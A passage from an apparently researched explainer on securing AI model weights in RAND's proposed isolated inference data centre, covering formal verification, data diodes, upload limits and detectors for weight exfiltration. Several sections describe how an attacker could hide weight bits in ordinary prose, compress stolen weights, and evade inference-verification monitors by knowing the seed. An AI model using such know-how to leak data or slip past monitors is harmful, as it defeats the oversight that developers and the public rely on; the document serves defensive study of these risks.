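Proofs of software have been very labour-intensive. The original proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of code, took roughly 20 person-years. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, a 2025 interview survey of 30 practitioners, examined why such methods are still not mainstream. Shull blames a shortage of experts, tools that are hard to fit into normal development, a lack of clear policy, and a mistaken belief that the methods always cost too much. A 2025 Pentagon assessment of one product found that formal methods had improved its cost, quality and schedule.

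A RAND study in June 2026 set out to determine whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the systems AI runs on, according to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a public discussion page. RAND is also funding a practical test. Galois' *High Voltage* describes an attempt to verify about 1,200 lines of code that perform the handshake inside Linux for WireGuard, a program that creates encrypted network connections. Many private networks and industrial systems already depend on this code.

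Two companies, Galois and Math, Inc., are using AI to attempt a machine-checked proof that the WireGuard code follows its protocol and handles memory safely. Galois is using a mature set of verification tools, and Math, Inc. is using Lean, a newer language for writing such proofs. At seL4's rate, verifying 1,200 lines would take nearly three person-years, but the project aims for days or weeks. If the attempt fails, the companies will document what stopped them. This is a good test for an SIDC because the code is real and about the size of a boundary device's software, although WireGuard already has a well-documented protocol to check the code against.

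If AI makes proofs that easy to produce, most of the remaining work will be writing the specifications. The designers of an SIDC must define for themselves what "secure" means for each component, and proving an incomplete definition would leave the same kind of gap as the WPA2 proofs did.

### Eight layers and the flaw they share

Since any single proof or barrier may fail, RAND's benchmark for SL5 requires eight independent layers of defence. The word "independent" matters a great deal to the arithmetic. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of breaching each layer. If the layers are independent, the chance of breaching all eight is 0.3 multiplied by itself eight times, or about 1 in 15,000. The chance rises steeply if a single flaw opens several layers:

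| Assumption | Chance of breaching all eight | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer is independent | 0.3⁸ = 0.0066% | 1 in 15,000 |
| Four layers share one flaw, and the other four are independent | 0.3⁵ = 0.24% | 1 in 410 |
| There is a 1% chance of a flaw that opens every layer, and otherwise all are independent | 1.0% | 1 in 99 |
| All eight layers share one flaw | 30% | 1 in 3 |

The 30% figure is only an illustration. With a 1% chance of a shared flaw, the eight layers are about 150 times weaker than the simple calculation suggests. Adding a ninth layer would barely help if it had the same flaw. The designers would do better to look for whatever the layers have in common, such as an operating system, a supplier, an administrator or a cryptographic library.

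Vertical integration can make this problem better or worse. Custom parts with few features have less in common with one another than eight security products running on the same operating system. But if one team writes the goals for every layer, a mistake in those goals may pass into all the layers, and the proofs will show only that each layer meets a faulty specification. One defence is deliberate variety. For links between sites, Thiergart and colleagues follow an NSA rule that requires two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers. An SIDC's designers could apply the same idea to specifications by having a separate team write its own and comparing the two.

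### Patches, ageing parts and waiting users

If someone finds a flaw in an SIDC's fixed software, the flaw remains until engineers write the correction, repair the proof and carry the new version in through the controls on physical inputs. Operators of an intermittent service can switch it off in the meantime, but a military user may not be able to wait. However, a fast update channel also gives attackers a way in, as the SolarWinds attack showed. For a small, verified program with few connections, slow updates are probably the lesser risk.

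They may still clash with the habits of RAND's intended customers. Shull describes a Pentagon acquisition policy, adopted by more than 80 programmes, that requires them to deliver working software at least once a year. An SIDC could meet that requirement with a planned annual shutdown, if engineers could also update the proofs each year. The Pentagon is still working out how to fit formal methods into continuous software development.

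The problem is harder for the model itself, because users regularly find new ways to talk a model out of its safety training, and a fixed model stays vulnerable to a new trick until its next update. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) gives a mathematical proof that NIST presents as support for monitoring and updating AI systems continuously. This vulnerability matters more for misuse than for theft, since a tricked model still can't send out more than the facility's hardware allows. An operator with a few known customers can deal with misuse by checking who they are and keeping records of what they ask.

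Custom parts become outdated quickly in a field that changes this fast. Equipment tailored to one model's architecture may run the next one slowly or not at all, and a supplier may stop making a part that only one building uses. Designers can limit this problem by using custom parts only at the boundaries, where the equipment passes short messages and its job changes little from one model to the next. Even so, a facility that takes several years to design and verify will probably open with chips that other companies are starting to replace.

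Demand for isolation may be larger than RAND's short list of uses implies. Haslam (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, reports that air-gapped servers have become vital to some big AI users. These companies want to protect their own data from an AI supplier, though, and a server on their own premises would do that without long delays. An SIDC also protects users' queries, but its main expense is protecting the supplier's weights, which these customers have little reason to pay for.

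National security fits the design best of the uses RAND recommends. An intelligence analyst can submit a large set of documents in the evening and read the results the next day, and intelligence agencies already employ cleared staff and guards. Emergency response fits less well. A service that runs intermittently could help plan for a flood or analyse the damage afterwards, but dispatchers can't wait for it during the flood. Nevo suggests another emergency use, in which a secure building could take in a model whose developers discover only after training that it is too dangerous to leave where it is. Delays would hardly matter for that use, but it would be very important to have the building ready in advance.

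Pilots are useful even if few customers want the finished service. Nevo proposes that the US Department of Defense or Department of Energy fund small facilities that run inference but not pretraining. Staff could learn to run them, engineers could test individual SL5 components, and government clients could use them for sensitive work. A pilot would also test the five choices in practice, so designers would learn whether operators kept asking for exceptions before spending far more on a larger site.

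### Money and progress by late 2026

Nevo estimated that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and thought the government should own them, with private partners helping to run them. A single inference building should cost much less, but AI companies still have little incentive to pay for one. Nevo argues that a company bears only a fraction of the harm if a foreign state steals or sabotages its model, and that it falls behind its competitors if it spends heavily on security and they don't. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) also argue that the US government should take responsibility for the security of frontier AI companies rather than leave it to business judgement.

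Most of the identifiable money has gone into research. RAND paid for its SIDC design from its own income and philanthropic gifts and grants, and it funds the WireGuard experiment. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is running pilot projects in formal methods from 2025 to 2028. More than 20 of its earlier efforts had already moved into defence programmes. The Institute for Security and Technology says the SL5 Task Force plans to prototype technical solutions where current security falls short.

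Government bodies and researchers are also writing standards. The US AI Action Plan called for new technical standards for high-security military and intelligence data centres, which IST, the same institute, welcomed. NIST (2026) held a workshop in July with talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards. NIST has also published its own draft guidance. The Institute for Progress (IFP) has proposed that a consortium of government and industry coordinate the building of a "fully verifiable data center", which would serve a related but different purpose.

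Construction is further off. In August 2026 RAND was still urging others to begin detailed design and prototyping. AI companies' defences remain far below SL5. In December, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report in which two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. That is less than one level above Thiergart's May 2025 estimate for most frontier companies.

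## Isolated zones, one-way links and the path of a query

An SIDC must take in queries and return answers without letting anyone outside open a connection to the machines that hold the weights. RAND's design splits the facility's computers into realms, isolated parts each with its own rules about what may enter and leave. It also uses one-way data diodes and formally verified protocols for messages between realms. RAND intends these measures to protect users' queries and the model's algorithms as well as its weights.

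### How a data diode works

An ordinary fibre-optic connection has a transmitter and a receiver at each end. A data diode leaves out the transmitter at the receiving end, so software there can't send anything back along the fibre, even if an attacker controls all of that software. A firewall can also block traffic in one direction, but it relies on software rules, which an attacker who takes over the firewall can change.

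The hardware can be simple. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) describes a diode built from about $70 of parts, whereas some commercial models cost more than $100,000. The design uses two converters that join copper network cables to fibre, with electrical tape over the receiving converter's transmit port. Ethernet equipment negotiates a connection before it sends data, so the design also feeds some of the sender's light back into its own receiver. An SIDC would need a receiving device with no transmitter, because a technician can peel off tape.

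### Sending without a reply

Most internet traffic depends on replies. Under TCP, the protocol that carries most web pages, two computers exchange messages to set up a connection before any data moves, and the receiver then acknowledges what arrives. TCP cannot work through a diode, which carries data in only one direction. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021), a paper on industrial control systems, describes a common workaround in which software on each side of the diode imitates the computer on the other side. The sending program gets its acknowledgement from the software on its own side, which cannot confirm that the data reached the real destination.

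A receiver that loses data also can't request it again. The sender has to transmit everything more than once or add error-correcting data that lets the receiver rebuild missing pieces. Story and den Besten sent one gigabit of data through their diode 10,000 times using netcat, a common program that has no protection against loss, and about 6% of the transfers failed.

In Story and den Besten's tests on Linux, 99.99% of the lost packets were dropped because the receiving program read them too slowly and its buffer overflowed. When they gave the program a separate thread for writing out data and limited the sender to 500 megabits a second, all 10,000 transfers succeeded. The remaining losses tended to come in clusters, so an immediate repeat of each packet might be lost along with the original. Their program, pydiode, sends a group of 100 packets and then repeats the whole group. It finishes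 by sending a digest, a short fingerprint of the data, so the receiver can detect a failed transfer, although it can't report the failure to the sender.

### Two diodes make a loop

Two long-established models describe what a single diode guarantees. Under the Bell–LaPadula model, a diode pointing into a facility keeps its secrets confidential even if an attacker has compromised the systems inside, because no information can leave. Under the Biba model, a diode pointing out protects the facility from tampering by less trusted systems, because the facility receives nothing from them. An SIDC needs traffic in both directions, so neither guarantee covers the whole facility.

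Separate one-way links are still much better than an ordinary connection. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), an electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, says diodes make it harder for an attacker to break in and remove data by the same network path. Its rules for connecting secret networks to others require isolated inward and outward paths, with independent security checks on each. An attacker would have to defeat both sets of checks, and couldn't hold a live session through either link.

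The attacker could still conduct a slow exchange by hiding an instruction in a query, waiting for the answer and sending another query. Removing the outward link would end the exchange, but customers would then get no answers. An SIDC therefore needs at least one outward channel, and designers can only keep it narrow and monitor it closely.

### Realms and the messages between them

Partitioning limits what an intruder gains from one successful attack. For example, a simple SIDC might have one realm that receives queries, another that holds the weights and runs the model, a third that delivers answers, and a fourth that controls the cooling system. An intruder who takes over the fourth realm could overheat the building but would have no path from there to the weights.

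Each realm has to treat messages from its neighbours as hostile, since an attacker may already control the neighbour. This is a good reason to keep the messages simple. A PDF, for example, can contain fonts, compressed images, scripts and other files in any combination, and a mistake in any of the code that handles them could let an attacker in.

A cross-realm message could instead be a record of exactly 4,096 bytes. Eight bytes might hold a request number, two the length of the text, and the remaining 4,086 the text itself, with zeros in any unused space. The checking device would then need only a few rules, such as rejecting a length above 4,086 or a non-zero byte after the end of the text. A complete proof is realistic for a program this small. Engineers would have to extend the proof for each optional field in the format, and again whenever operators added a message type.

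One-way links make the proof easier because the two sides never negotiate. The 2017 attack on WPA2 worked by making a device process a repeated handshake message, and a handshake is impossible over a diode. Repeated messages are still a hazard because senders transmit everything more than once, so the specification must require the receiver to act on each message only once.

The Australian rules also call for "protocol breaks" at each network layer. At a protocol break, a device extracts the content of a message, discards the addressing and control data around it, and sends the content on in a new message. An attack that relies on malformed control data therefore does not get past that device.

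### One query, step by step

The following illustrative route combines the parts that RAND names with practices from government systems. A real facility might arrange them differently. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes such a route as a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*.

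Suppose an intelligence analyst asks the model about a shipping company. The analyst's computer encrypts the query, signs it and sends it to a reception server at the edge of the facility. This server has an ordinary network connection, so the designers should expect a state to break into it. An intruder could delay or delete the query, but couldn't read it without the key or alter it without invalidating the signature.

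The reception server passes the query to a small device that checks its format. Only this device should connect to the inward diode, because guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) requires that nothing can bypass a security check. The device verifies the signature first, then decrypts the query and applies the format rules. *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) proposes an isolated AI terminal that also receives data over a one-way link, and lists several attacks that such a link doesn't stop, including messages that overflow the decoder's memory and files that expand enormously when decompressed. Checking the signature first blocks these attacks from anyone who can't sign queries. An intruder on the analyst's own computer could sign a malicious message, but the fixed format would tightly limit what it could contain. Some manufacturers, such as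 Oakdoor, build the format check into the diode's hardware.

A format check cannot detect whether a properly formatted query is meant to manipulate the model. Thiergart and colleagues propose that operators screen all incoming data for manipulative content, hold it in a physically separate staging area until it passes, and have people review anything flagged. They concede that the best available methods are inadequate against sophisticated attackers, so designers should assume that some hostile queries will reach the model.

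The approved query then crosses the inward diode. An attacker might flood this link to make the receiver lose other people's queries. The checking device can prevent this by sending every query twice, at a fixed rate that the receiver can handle. GCSB's *Diodes*, part of the New Zealand government's security manual, notes that a sudden change in the amount of traffic can be a sign of malicious activity, so operators should monitor this too. The analyst gets no confirmation that the query has arrived.

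In the inference realm, the worst case is a query that exploits a software flaw and gives the attacker control of a machine that can read the weights. Even then, the attacker can't open a connection to the outside. Fixed software makes such a flaw less likely, and operators could restart the machines from a read-only copy after each batch of queries, which would remove an intruder who had changed only the software in memory. An earlier set of 13 NCSC principles, listed in UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security*, includes protection against persistent compromise and isolation between sessions, without which text from one customer's query might appear in another customer's answer.

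The model's answer goes to a second checking device, which has to be able to read it. If the inference realm encrypted the answer first, it would look like random data, and the device couldn't distinguish it from stolen weights. Hardware that the inference realm doesn't control therefore has to encrypt the answer for the analyst after the check. This conflicts with a proposal by Thiergart and colleagues that AI chips encrypt their results before the host computer can read them. An SIDC could use both measures if the checking device had a key to decrypt the chip's output.

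The output check can reject anything that isn't plain text in the approved format, but it can't reliably find a message hidden in ordinary prose. An attacker who controlled the inference software could have it write "big" when the next bit of the weights is a zero and "large" when it is a one. With one such choice every ten words, a 500-word answer would leak 50 bits and still read normally. The remaining defence is to limit how much data leaves in total.

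The answer then crosses the outward diode at a scheduled time, so that its release doesn't reveal how long the computation took. An outsider can't send commands back through this link because the inner side has no receiver. A delivery server holds the encrypted answer until the analyst collects it. An intruder on the server could withhold the answer but not read it, and a signature added after the output check would expose any alteration. If nothing arrives, the analyst can't tell whether the query or the answer went missing, and has to send the query again.

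### Loading and replacing the weights

The weights are far larger than any query, and the developer has to move them from the place where it trained the model. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires encrypted physical media for any transfer out of a Weight Enclave that exceeds the enclave's limit on outgoing data, so a newly trained model would leave on drives. Two authorised people must approve operations on the weights, and at least one must be a custodian with the draft's highest level of vetting.

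Comer and Young restrict what can physically enter an SIDC but don't rule out deliveries. A model could arrive as encrypted weights on drives that staff connect only to a separate loading realm, which passes the weights, still encrypted, through a diode to the inference realm. The decryption key would travel by another route and never enter the loading realm. A thief who stole the drives in transit would get only encrypted data, and malware on a drive would have no direct contact with the machines that run the model. Staff could shred the drives afterwards.

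At 500 megabits a second, a two-terabyte model would take about nine hours to cross the diode, or 18 if the loading realm sent everything twice. Sending a file this large twice would be worthwhile. In Story and den Besten's tests on Linux, eight of 400,000 one-gigabit transfers failed for reasons other than an overflowing buffer. Two terabytes equals 16,000 of those transfers, so at the same rate the model would have roughly a one in four chance of at least one such failure.

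Once the weights are inside, the facility has to check that they are the right ones. A digital signature from the developer would show that nobody had altered them on the way. The file should contain only numbers in a fixed order, because some common model file formats can also carry code that runs when someone opens the file. But a signature doesn't show that the model was sound when the developer signed it. Srinivasan and Vasu list poisoned weights among the attacks that can arrive over a one-way link, and their defence relies on trusting whoever sends the signed data. An SIDC would similarly depend on the security of the developer's training site.

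A replacement model could follow the same route during a planned shutdown. Staff could load it into separate storage, run a fixed set of questions and compare the answers with those recorded at the training site. They could do this inside the building, so no extra data would have to leave. The facility should also reject any model with a lower version number than the current one, or an attacker could reinstall an old, properly signed model with a known weakness. Changing the model's architecture would be riskier than updating only the weights, because the inference software would also have to change, and engineers would have to test and sign the new code before it could run beside the weights.

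### How the SL5 network differs

The SL5 Task Force's draft also isolates the machines that hold the weights, but its design has to work for researchers who change their software often. The table compares the two designs.

| | SIDC | SL5 Network |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the model | Customers | The company's own staff and AI systems |
| Where answers go | Out of the facility | Out of the Weight Enclave, into a larger air-gapped network |
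| Software beside the weights | Fixed | Can change, after testing and signing |
| Main control on the way out | Data diodes and verified protocols | A hardware limit on the rate of outgoing data |
| Links between sites | None needed | Encrypted, with two devices from different suppliers in a row |

Machines inside a Weight Enclave run only code on an approved list, and AI chips verify the code's signature before running it. The draft bans interactive coding environments there, so a researcher can't type commands directly into a machine that holds the weights. Experiments written by AI models run in confined machines elsewhere on the SL5 Network, where code doesn't need a full human review.

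Cables carrying traffic from a Weight Enclave out of the protected area have to run through hardened, alarmed conduits, even though the data is encrypted. Enclaves at different sites may not connect directly to one another at all.

The SL5 Network has an advantage if the boundary around the weights fails. A thief who gets data out of an enclave must still get it out of an air-gapped network in a guarded building, whereas an SIDC's answers go straight to outside customers. However, the SL5 Network gives many more people and programs a chance to attack the enclave from nearby. An SIDC's boundary is easier to prove correct, and the proof matters more because fewer protections remain if the boundary fails.

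### What defence systems show

Defence and intelligence agencies already use similar links, known as cross-domain solutions, to move data between networks with different levels of classification. The US Navy, for example, uses a program called Radiant Mercury to pass information from more classified networks to less classified ones. *vCDS* (Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues) describes three common arrangements. An operator can switch between separate computers, one for each network, often moving files on removable drives. A single computer can instead run a separate virtual machine for each network. The third option is to connect the networks with data diodes, which nuclear power plants also use.

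This record shows that one-way links are practical, but it provides less evidence about whether they would stop a top-priority state operation. According to Daughety and colleagues, some of whom worked for the US Air Force, existing systems rely on trusted components that lack formal proofs. Outsiders can't check the specifications or evaluation results, so they can't tell whether the evaluations were sound. These critics are proposing a replacement built on the verified seL4 kernel, and they identify weaknesses but don't document any thefts.

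The better-documented failures involve routes around a protected link, such as malware carried on USB devices and accidental connections to the internet. Staff who find the approved link slow or unreliable also have a reason to carry files by hand, so reliable transfers help keep an SIDC secure.

Defence experience is also less reassuring about answers than about queries. Military diodes typically carry data from a less secret network to a more secret one. A query would enter an SIDC in the same direction, but the answer has to go the other way. Agencies can make that direction safer by restricting what a message may contain. For example, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) lists fixed-format messages between government and military systems among the uses of cross-domain solutions, and Oakdoor's browsing system lets only authorised keyboard and mouse commands leave the secure side.

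An SIDC that outputs free text gives an attacker far more room to hide data than either of these systems does. For some jobs the operator could restrict the answers as well. If the model only had to sort each intercepted message into one of 16 categories, each answer would need just four bits.

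## Limiting how much data can leave

A model's weights take up far more space than its answers. A 500-word answer is about 3 kilobytes of text, so a 2-terabyte model is the size of roughly 670 million answers. If a facility's outgoing link can carry little more than its answers, even an attacker who controls every computer inside needs a long time to send out the weights. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets out this argument in detail.

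Like a one-way link, the limit has to be in hardware, where an intruder on the servers can't change it. Redwood Research suggests using cables that are physically too slow to move the weights quickly, along with several independent meters to count the outgoing data. In an SIDC, the natural place for the limit is the outward diode. If there are several outgoing links, the limit has to cover their total, since a thief could send part of the weights through each.

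The SL5 draft requires such a limit on everything that leaves a Weight Enclave. Under its control SC-7(10), *Prevent Exfiltration*, organisations must set the rate according to the model's size and the attackers they expect, so that theft would take too long "even if attempts go undetected". The control assumes that models are substantially larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary, and it calls for other controls where they aren't. Organisations can keep the outputs small by removing the model's intermediate reasoning, or by sending out only a high-level plan for a weaker model to carry out.

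Anthropic's ASL-3 security measures already include limits on outgoing bandwidth, according to *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the research institute MIRI.

### How long a theft would take

The shortest time in which a thief could send out a model is

T = 8·S·c / B

where T is the time in seconds, S is the size of the weights in bytes, c is the fraction of that size left after compression, and B is the link's capacity in bits per second. The 8 converts bytes to bits. For 2 terabytes of uncompressed weights and a link of 1 megabit a second, T is 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. At 100 kilobits a second it is about five years. If the thief first compresses the weights eightfold, the 185 days fall to about 23.

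RAND's benchmark allows 50 gigabytes a month to leave its isolated network, an average of about 154 kilobits a second. At that rate, 2 terabytes would take 40 months to leave, or five months after eightfold compression.

Eightfold compression is a realistic assumption. Engineers usually compress a model only about fourfold, because they need it to run efficiently straight away. A thief can compress it further and repair the damage later with extra training. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model. They reduced it from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, about a fourteenth of its size, and then trained it on roughly 0.01% as much data as its developers had used. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%.

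Brown and colleagues have weaker evidence for larger models. A 7-billion-weight model fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.5 bits per weight, although it received only a twentieth as much repair training. The weights of a 70-billion-weight model stayed close to the originals at 0.1 bits each, which would be 160-fold compression, but the researchers did not fully test whether that model still worked. It seems prudent to plan for 16-fold compression and not to rule out more. If the owner already stores the model at four bits per weight, a thief gains less by compressing it further.

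Compression also gives the defender less time to notice the theft. Brown and colleagues modelled the theft of a 1.8-trillion-weight model through a public text service. They assumed the attacker controlled 200,000 accounts and could use a tenth of the data in each answer. With their figures, the theft takes 6,000 days without compression and 188 days with 32-fold compression. If the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing each day, this compression raises the attacker's chance of finishing undetected from about 0.25% to 83%.

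Owners can do little to prevent compression. When Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist it, the compressed weights took up only 3–10% more space. They had more success with a hidden watermark that identifies where and when a copy was stolen, though it doesn't prevent the theft. The watermark survived further training, but they did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it.

### How much data the users need

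The limit can't be lower than the traffic customers need. A typical vocabulary contains about 100,000 tokens, so each token carries at most about 17 bits (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*). If 10,000 people each receive 50 tokens a second, the service needs 8.5 megabits a second. At that rate, 2 terabytes of weights could leave in about 22 days.

| People receiving answers at once | Link needed | Time to send 2 TB | Time after 16-fold compression |
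|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 kbit/s | 60 years | 3.7 years |
| 100 | 85 kbit/s | 6 years | 136 days |
| 1,000 | 850 kbit/s | 218 days | 14 days |
| 10,000 | 8.5 Mbit/s | 22 days | 33 hours |
| 1 million | 850 Mbit/s | 5 hours | 20 minutes |

The first column shows the number of people receiving text at the same moment, which is usually a small share of a service's users. A service that answers immediately needs a link fast enough for its busiest moments, and a thief can use the spare capacity the rest of the time. An SIDC tolerates delay, so it can queue its answers and use a link that matches average demand.

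Suppose the operator wants stealing 2 terabytes of weights to take at least a year, even after 16-fold compression. The link can then carry no more than about 32 kilobits a second, which is enough for only 37 people at once. Over a whole day, however, it can carry about 160 million tokens. If each intelligence analyst needs 20 answers of 500 tokens a day, the link could serve 16,000 analysts. AI agents would use up this capacity much faster, unless most of their work stayed inside the building.

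At a large commercial service, a data limit high enough for normal traffic would delay a thief by only about a day. *text compression can help secure model weights*, a blog post about the research by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about a terabyte in size. To finish in a day, the thief would have to replace every customer's answers, which people would notice, so a secret theft would take longer.

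Redwood Research was more hopeful in 2024 because it expected models to grow along with demand. It imagined a GPT-6 with 100 terabytes of compressed weights that would generate about 200 trillion tokens in six months. Demand has grown about that much. One commenter on the later post noted that OpenAI's API alone handled 8.64 trillion tokens a day in October 2025. If a tenth of those were output, the API would generate about 160 trillion tokens in six months. But the same commenter estimated that frontier models were only 1 to 10 terabytes. Commercial services therefore fit the SL5 draft's assumption less well than Redwood Research's forecast implied.

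Images and sound need far more bandwidth than text. In Brown and colleagues' model, one image a day multiplies a user's traffic by about 50, half an hour of speech by about 1,000, and half an hour of video by more than 38,000. An SIDC that returns only text can therefore have a much tighter limit on outgoing data.

The assumption also fails when the secret part of a model is small. Some organisations run a public model with a private adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises it for their work. *text compression can help secure model weights* gives the size of such adapters as 10 to 200 megabytes, and estimates that the ordinary outgoing traffic of a team of about 20 people could carry an adapter out in 20 minutes to 8 hours.

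### Compressing the answers

Operators could also tighten the limit by compressing answers. Redwood Research proposed keeping copies of a weaker model, whose theft the owner could tolerate, on both sides of the boundary. The weaker model predicts each token of the answer. The inner side sends a code that is very short when the prediction is good, and the outer side uses its copy of the model to rebuild the text.

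Rinberg and colleagues tested this on real chatbot conversations, using a 7-billion-weight model to make the predictions. The answers shrank to 18% of their original size, or about 10% when the model had adapters for different topics. At 10%, a service for 10,000 simultaneous users would need only 0.85 megabits a second, and stealing 2 terabytes of uncompressed weights would take 218 days instead of 22. A thief who compressed the weights 16-fold could still finish in two weeks.

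The researchers also tried sending much less than the full answer. A small model drafted a solution and asked ten yes-or-no questions about it, and a stronger model answered each with a single bit. This closed 23–72% of the performance gap between the two models on easier tests and 7–38% on harder ones. On the easier tests, though, the small model did almost as well when it answered its own questions, so most of the gain there came from rechecking its work.

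Compression by prediction is fragile because both copies of the weaker model must calculate exactly the same probabilities. A tiny numerical difference can garble the rest of a message. Compression would also make an SIDC's output-checking device far harder to prove correct, because the device would have to run a language model to read the answers. For an SIDC with few users, sending uncompressed text slowly is probably better.

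### Finding weights hidden in answers

Monitoring can slow a thief further. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) made an early proposal to flag text to which a language model assigns an unusually low probability, and to limit only how much flagged text can leave. If the limit were 100 megabytes a day, stealing 2 terabytes of weights as flagged text would take 20,000 days. But a capable attacker can hide data in ordinary-looking text that such a filter would pass.

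*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes recomputing the answers instead. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software uses random numbers to pick one. If the random numbers come from a recorded starting value, called a seed, a trusted server can repeat the calculation and see which token the software should have picked. If someone changed the wording to carry hidden data, the tokens would not match.

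Some mismatches occur without an attack. AI chips may add numbers in a different order each time, and the resulting rounding differences can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. In these experiments, about 2% of tokens were ambiguous in this way, and an attacker could still hide data in them. For an open model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues calculated that less than 0.5% of the answers' capacity remained available for hidden data, with a false-positive rate below 1%. This would slow a theft at least 200-fold. If a terabyte of answers left each day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

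Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because the server can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. The server can also check only a random sample of messages. If 1% of messages contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The method fails if the attacker controls the checking server, alters the logs, chooses the seeds or can predict which messages the server will check.

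In an SIDC the checking server would need its own copy of the weights, so it would have to be inside the building and separate from the machines it checks. Since users already accept delays, the server could check every answer before it is released. The facility's fixed software should also help, because any software change can cause innocent mismatches.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) presents a way to reduce false alarms. Innocent mismatches appeared in 41–87% of complete answers, depending on the model, so a single mismatch is poor evidence of theft. When the 2025 detector was set to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, it raised one on nearly every honest series of answers. The new method adds up evidence across answers and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, provided that the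 queries, model and software stay similar to those used for calibration.

Attackers who didn't know the seed set off this alarm in every simulated series on all four models tested, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. Attackers who knew the seed could restrict their changes to near-ties, and sometimes escaped detection. The alarm caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token on one model but missed a leak of 0.030 on another throughout a test of 250 answers.

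At 0.03 bits per token, a service with 10,000 simultaneous users would leak 15 kilobits a second. Two terabytes would take 34 years to leak at that rate, or about two years if compressed 16-fold. Good detection could therefore protect a service that is too busy to rely on a bandwidth limit alone, as long as attackers can't find a faster way to hide data.

At the same rate, a secret as small as a 256-bit encryption key could leave in about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens. Someone who had copied the encrypted drives that brought the weights to the building could then use the key to decrypt them. The inference software should therefore never be able to read the key.

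### What a limit does not stop

Distillation needs only the answers that a service is supposed to provide. A million answers of 500 tokens each, collected by a customer to train an imitation, would amount to about a gigabyte, a two-thousandth of the size of the weights. The 32-kilobit-per-second link that would take a year to send the compressed weights could send those answers in about three days.

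In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of this kind of copying on an industrial scale. If the accusations are correct, the companies did not need to break into a data centre, and a limit on total outgoing data would have restricted honest customers as much as it restricted them. Brown and colleagues note that distilled models have typically performed significantly worse than the originals, but a rival may still find one useful. A separate quota for each of an SIDC's few customers would be a better protection.

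Ordinary answers can also reveal part of the weights. Researchers recovered one component of several OpenAI models this way. Returning only text, without the model's probabilities, should give an attacker less information. RAND treats distillation and extraction as independent routes to theft, so strong protection against one attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another.

An intruder could also distil the model inside the building and send out the smaller copy. A 20-gigabyte copy could be sent out in less than two days at 1 megabit a second. Redwood Research thought the distillation would be hard to hide because the training would occupy many chips for a long time. It was more worried that intruders might leave the weights in place and use the hacked machines to run the model for themselves. A bandwidth limit would restrict how many answers they could take out, but it would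 not restrict what they asked or stop someone from carrying out a drive.

### The dispute over rate limits

RAND reports that its experts had a "heated debate" about limiting the output of systems with access to the weights. Some considered it incredibly useful and thought it would barely affect legitimate users. Others said it was ineffective and impossible to impose without severely harming legitimate use.

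The arithmetic supports the first group for a facility like an SIDC if the model is large, the answers are text, and users are willing to wait. The limit must also cover every outgoing link and account for compression of the weights. Under those conditions, thousands of analysts could use a model that would take a year to steal through the network.

For a consumer service, the second group is mostly right. A limit high enough to give customers immediate answers would let a thief take the weights within about a day, and one low enough to prevent that would cut off most customers. A limit could still stop a thief from taking everything in a few minutes, before anyone could respond.

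In 2024, the Redwood Research essay put the chance that upload limits could, at relatively low cost, force thieves to physically attack the building at about 25%. It gave about 60% to the weaker claim that limits, combined with compressed answers, would be a useful line of defence. Both estimates were for AI companies' ordinary services, where users expect quick answers. The odds should be better for an SIDC, whose operator can choose the number of users and make them wait.

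## Chips, suppliers, buildings and staff

A limit on outgoing data cannot stop someone who copies the weights onto a drive inside the building and walks out with it. Such an attacker may have taken over a server, planted a part in it before delivery, got into the server room or recruited an employee. Protection then depends on the chips, the purchasing process, the building's physical security and the rules for staff.

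### Decrypting the weights in a protected area

Encryption protects the weights on a stolen drive, but an AI chip has to decrypt them before it can compute with them. Homomorphic encryption would remove that step by letting chips calculate with encrypted numbers, but it is not yet fast enough for AI inference, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. Confidential computing instead restricts where decryption happens. The hardware closes off part of the machine so that even the operating system can't read the memory there, and disables the debugging tools that could show what that part is doing.

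The weights reach this protected area in five steps:

1. The host computer copies the encrypted weights into the protected area. The host never has the key.
2. The protected area creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the protected area can decrypt it.
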